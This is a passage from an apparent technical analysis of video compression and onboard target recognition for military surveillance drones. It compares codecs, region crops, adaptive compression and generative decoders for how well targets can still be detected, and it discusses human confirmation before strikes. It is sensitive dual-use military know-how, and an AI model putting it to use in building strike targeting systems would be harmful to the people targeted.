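| Selection of crops | Crops | Added bitrate (kbit/s) | Mean confidence, video → crop | Crops with higher confidence |
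|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 59 | 12.3 | 0.159 → 0.154 | 54% |
| Balanced | 110 | 25.8 | 0.149 → 0.166 | 60% |

These results only weakly support the idea. The pilot processed 60 frames from one sequence. It measured the classifier's confidence but never checked whether the labels were right, so a crop that raised confidence in a wrong label counted as a gain. The classifier was trained on everyday photographs, and its confidence was near 0.16 in either case, which is close to guessing. With the strict selection, mean confidence fell slightly.

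The comparison also favoured the crops, because their data came on top of the 0.801 Mbit/s. The study's plan for a fair test divides the budget into 0.65 Mbit/s for video and 0.15 for crops. By the 12% rule of thumb, the reduction would raise the video's quantization parameter by less than two steps, and the 0.15 Mbit/s would carry about 12 crops a second. This split looks like a good trade, but the pilot didn't test it.

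The detector that chose the crops ran on the compressed video, so it would never have chosen a crop for a truck that the codec had erased. Running the detector on the original frames, which the drone already has, would avoid this.

Qi and colleagues mention an earlier system, DDS, in which the receiver requests a second, sharper version of regions where its detector is uncertain. The stronger model therefore selects the regions, but the request adds a round trip over the link, and the detector can't flag a target that left no trace in the first version.

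### Coding for machines

Coding for machines tries to preserve what a recognition model needs instead of minimizing average pixel error. The Moving Picture Experts Group (MPEG), which helped develop H.264 and H.265, is writing two standards for it. SIGMM Records' *MPEG Column* reports that both advanced at the group's 156th meeting, which MPEG (2026) had scheduled for 17 to 23 October. Video Coding for Machines is now a final draft, the last stage before publication, and Feature Coding for Machines is one stage behind.

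Video Coding for Machines adds steps before and after an ordinary codec. The sender can shrink the picture, leave out frames or give important regions more bits. The receiver can enlarge the picture and synthesize the missing frames. Synthesized frames call for caution in surveillance because they show a vehicle where software estimates it was, so a tracker may follow a smooth path that the vehicle never took.

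The inner codec can be one that drones already carry. *Emerging Standards for Machine-to-Machine Video Coding* (2025) compared inner codecs by the bitrate needed for the same accuracy. On average, H.265 needed only 1.39% more than its successor, H.266, while H.264 needed 32.28% more. For tracking, H.264 needed 8.79% more.

Feature Coding for Machines splits the recognition network between the drone and the ground station. The drone runs the first layers, compresses their output and sends it to the ground station, which runs the remaining layers. MPEG intends this for uses that need to distribute the computation or get better accuracy per bit than decoded video allows.

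If the first layers reduce a frame of 1280 by 720 pixels to a grid of 160 by 90 points with 128 numbers at each, they output 1.8 million numbers, about twice as many as the frame has pixels. The saving depends on how many of those numbers the encoder can round or drop without changing the detections, and detecting a faint target may depend on a few weak ones.

Sending features also makes the two halves of the model depend on each other. SIGMM Records lists as an open question whether a ground station can upgrade its half while drones keep theirs unchanged. An analyst can't confirm a truck is there by looking at a grid of features, so a military user would need some video as well.

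### Do the gains hold for another detector?

A force may change its recognition model several times during a drone's life, so a codec that helps only one detector has limited value. In *Symmetric Entropy-Constrained Video Coding for Machines*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that many machine codecs need retraining for every new task. They instead trained a single codec to preserve the features of a general-purpose vision network. Compared with H.266's reference software, it needed 46.2% fewer bits for detection and 44.9% fewer for tracking, without training on either task. The gains can therefore carry over to new models, at least where those models rely on features similar to the ones the codec learned to preserve.

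Results were less encouraging when Qi and colleagues tested published codecs on 200 drone pictures from VisDrone. Nobody had tuned the codecs to aerial scenes or to the team's detector. The table gives the saving over AVIF for the same accuracy on tiny objects.

| Codec | Designed for | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| TransTIC | Machines | 22.7% |
| Adapt-ICMH | Machines | 20.5% |
| mbt2018-mean | Human viewers | 28.5% |
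| cheng2020-anchor | Human viewers | 35.0% |

All four codecs beat AVIF, but the two adapted for machines saved less than the two designed for human viewers. The codecs also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of machine tuning. It does suggest that such tuning helps little when both the detector and the scenes differ from those used in tuning.

Region-of-interest coding held up better when the detector on the ground changed. With a different detector at each end, the value-against-cost rule still needed 47.5% fewer bits than tuned threshold coding for tiny objects. The drone's detector mattered more on UAVDT, the other drone benchmark, where the rule saved 41.2% with a detector trained on UAVDT but only 6.5% with one trained on VisDrone. The interval for the second figure ran from 48.5% fewer bits to 17.8% more. An army could probably replace the ground model without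 losing the benefit, but it would have to retrain the drone's detector for a new theatre.

### Letting the detector set the compression

The methods so far decide where the data go. Another approach adjusts the overall compression to how well recognition is working. Wan, Park and Seok (2026), in *OASIS*, designed such a system for cars, with a cable between the camera and the computer. The camera transforms each block of 8 by 8 pixels into 64 coefficients and discards x of them, a compression ratio of 64 / (64 − x). After each frame, software calculates

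J = 64^(1−α) × x^α × (mean confidence of the detected objects)

and changes x in whichever direction raises J. The setting α determines how strongly the system favours compression. With α = 1, J is simply x times the mean confidence. Discarding 48 coefficients at a confidence of 0.80 gives 38.4, and discarding 52 at 0.78 gives 40.6, so the system compresses harder. If 56 lowers the confidence to 0.70, J falls to 39.2 and the system backs off.

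The formula has a serious flaw for surveillance, because the mean covers only objects that the detector still finds. For example, four vehicles with confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 have a mean of 0.75. If stronger compression makes the detector miss the fourth vehicle and lowers the other confidences by 0.02 each, the mean rises to 0.85. The system then compresses harder still, even though it has lost a vehicle.

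Wan and colleagues justify using confidence by its correlation of 0.998 with precision. That doesn't cover recall, and their results on street videos of pedestrians show the difference:

| Method | Compression ratio | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1:1 | 72.9% | 80.8% |
| OASIS | 5.5:1 on average | 70.8% | 81.2% |
| H.264, fixed | 5.5:1 | 71.7% | 80.8% |
| H.264, fixed | 20:1 | 63.9% | 80.8% |

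Recall fell only slightly at these mild ratios. But the detector found slightly more people with fixed H.264 at the same ratio, so adapting the compression did not improve detection. It was faster, taking an estimated 4.5 milliseconds per frame to compress, send and decompress, against 17.7 for H.264. The camera was a computer model based on a much smaller chip.

The system worked about equally well with a large detector and with one that had an eleventh as many parameters. This only partly tests whether the system transfers between detectors, because it uses the confidence scores from whichever detector is in use.

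This would be harder over a datalink, where feedback would arrive late. When Wan and colleagues let the system adjust only every fourth frame, the average compression ratio fell from 5.5 to 3.5. A weak link also limits the bitrate, so a drone whose detector loses confidence can't just compress less. It could instead send fewer frames or a smaller area at better quality. To detect targets lost in compression, the drone could run the detector on each frame before and after compression and compare the counts.

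### Generative codecs

A generative codec sends a short description of the picture, and a neural network at the receiver generates a picture that fits it. The network fills in details the description omits with plausible ones based on its training. Heavy compression therefore produces a sharp picture instead of a blurred one, but the sharp details may be wrong.

The savings are large. *Generative Transmission* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compressed 720p video to 0.006 bits per pixel, which would be 83 kbit/s for the example stream. Its method scored 0.185 on LPIPS, which compares features of the original and decoded pictures, while H.265 scored 0.328 (lower is better). The paper did not test a detector on the decoded pictures. Decoding took 62 seconds on average, or 41 when the receiver could reuse earlier work, and a car at 15 m/s travels about 600 metres in 41 seconds.

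The method also saves data by reusing stable parts of earlier clips, and it trains the network to fill gaps left by lost packets. If a drone's link loses the packets that show a truck driving into view, the network could fill the gap with the empty road from earlier clips.

Some evidence supports using generative codecs for recognition. *Diff-ICMH* (2025) argues that blurred pictures differ from the sharp ones a model was trained on, and that realistic texture reduces this mismatch. It compared a recognition network's internal features for original and decoded pictures, and found smaller differences with a generative codec than with two codecs that minimize pixel error. The learned codec for drone images mentioned earlier, which left detection scores for vehicles and buildings almost unchanged, also supports this view. But both results are averages, so they don't rule out changes to individual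 objects.

#### Evidence of changed objects

In *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) pushed existing generative codecs below their usual bitrates on everyday photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. Objects deformed or disappeared, and the meaning of scenes changed. The researchers then built a codec that avoids malformed pictures even at 16 bits per photograph. A vision-language model assessed the decoded pictures, first on their own and then by comparing their contents with the originals. As the bitrate fell, the pictures stayed almost as recognizable and natural, but they matched the originals less and less.

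A 256-by-256 picture has 65,536 (2^16) pixels, so identifying one of them takes exactly 16 bits. A 16-bit description could give the location of a single vehicle and nothing else, so the decoder has to invent almost everything in the picture it produces.

Zhang and colleagues consider this gradual drift an improvement over malformed objects. It is arguably worse for surveillance, because an analyst who sees a deformed truck can at least tell that the picture is unreliable.

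Hofer and Böhme (2024) reach a similar conclusion about neural compression in general in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*. Details can look flawless but differ in meaning from the original, which makes the errors hard or impossible to detect. Their taxonomy gives a special warning flag to errors that alter symbols, which would include vehicle markings.

#### What a perceptual score can hide

Some perceptual scores compare whole sets of pictures rather than each picture with its own original. The Fréchet distance, which Zhang and colleagues also report, compares the statistics of the decoded set with those of the originals. If a decoder returned 100 aerial pictures in the wrong order, the distance would be zero because the two sets would be identical, even though nearly every picture would show the wrong place.

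LPIPS compares each picture with its original, but like PSNR it averages over the frame, so drawing a truck in place of a small armoured vehicle would barely change the score.

*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026), on reconstructing images from incomplete measurements, distinguishes visible artifacts from plausible details that are inconsistent with the original. A ground station can't identify the second kind because it doesn't have the original for comparison. Testers would have to measure these errors beforehand by labelling a clean recording and counting the vehicles that changed type, vanished or appeared on empty ground in the reconstruction. No published test seems to have done this for drone video. Until one does, a detection in an image reconstructed by a generative model is weak evidence that the camera recorded such an object.

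### Recognition on board

A model on the drone processes the camera's images before they are compressed and sent, so neither the codec nor the link can make it miss a target. The results take very little data to send. Qi and colleagues attach a 14-byte record to each region, giving its position, size and score. Reporting 20 targets once a second in that form would need 2.2 kbit/s. During a link outage, the drone can keep searching and report later.

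Recognizing targets on board requires a smaller model. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* describes a steep trade-off between a model's abilities and the size, weight and power that a drone can spare. The most capable models have to run on computers outside the drone, which requires links that an enemy can jam. GovAI estimates that models as capable as today's best will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years. The estimate doesn't cover whether those models would run fast enough or perform reliably, which GovAI treats as separate problems.

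These limits matter most for large general-purpose models, which could judge a whole situation. Detectors for vehicles and people are much smaller, and light modules such as MediaOneBox can run them on a drone. According to GovAI, Nvidia's Jetsons are the most widely fielded chips for on-board computing, and China and Russia use them too. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes Russia's effort to build its own industry for AI-equipped drones.

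Shrinking a detector lowers its accuracy, even when it is already small. Qi and colleagues tested a very small detector and a medium-sized one on clean VisDrone pictures, which allows a rough comparison between the loss from using a smaller detector and the loss from compression. The table shows how much of the medium detector's AP on clean pictures remains in each case.

| Arrangement | Tiny objects | All objects |
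|---|---|---|
| Very small detector on board, clean pictures | 39% | 67% |
| Medium detector on the ground, 0.10 bits per pixel | 25% | 59% |
| Medium detector on the ground, 0.20 bits per pixel | 53% | 80% |

By this estimate, the small onboard detector does better than the ground detector at 0.10 bits per pixel and worse at 0.20. The figures come from different sets of pictures, and the ground detector was helped by examining each picture in about seven overlapping parts. They also apply to stills coded separately, so with video the ground detector would overtake the onboard one at a lower bitrate. Still, they suggest that a very small onboard model would help a drone little near its ground station but may help it a lot at the edge of its range.

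A model trained on recorded downlink video may also do worse on the raw pictures it gets on board, so its developers need video recorded on the aircraft.

#### Confirming a target from the ground

The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* finds that drone autonomy is improving but still requires significant involvement from pilots. If a person has to confirm a target before an attack, even a drone that recognizes targets on board has to send the picture over the datalink.

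A compressed clip may be too degraded for an analyst to check the onboard model's detections. The model may report a truck where the analyst sees only a smooth patch, because the codec removed the detail the model used. The analyst then has to reject a correct detection or approve a target that nobody on the ground can see. Even when the analyst can see an object in the clip, it may be impossible to tell what it is, since identifying a vehicle takes more detail than detecting it.

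A crop of 64 by 64 pixels at 3 bits per pixel takes 12,288 bits, which a 0.8 Mbit/s link can send in about 15 milliseconds and a 25 kbit/s link in about half a second. Even a link too slow for useful video can therefore carry a sharp still of one vehicle. But a tight crop leaves out the surroundings, including any civilians nearby, so a person deciding whether to attack also needs a wider view.

A generative codec would be a particularly poor choice for that picture. *Diff-ICMH* guides its decoder partly with tags that describe the content. If a military version took its tags from the onboard detector, and the detector mislabeled an object as a tank, the decoder could draw a tank. The analyst would then be checking the label against an image partly based on that label.

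People can catch false alarms by looking at crops of detected targets, but they can't see targets the detector missed. One remedy is for the small onboard detector to propose regions generously and for a larger model on the ground to decide what they contain. In development tests by Qi and colleagues, the value-against-cost rule needed no more data with the very small detector on the drone than with the medium one, even though the small one was much less accurate. Proposing regions therefore seems easier than recognizing what is in them.

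The drone could also send random crops from places its detector ignored. With 5% of a 0.8 Mbit/s link, it could send about 195 a minute. If the ground model or an analyst found vehicles in these crops, the crew would learn during the flight that the onboard detector was missing targets, and roughly how often.
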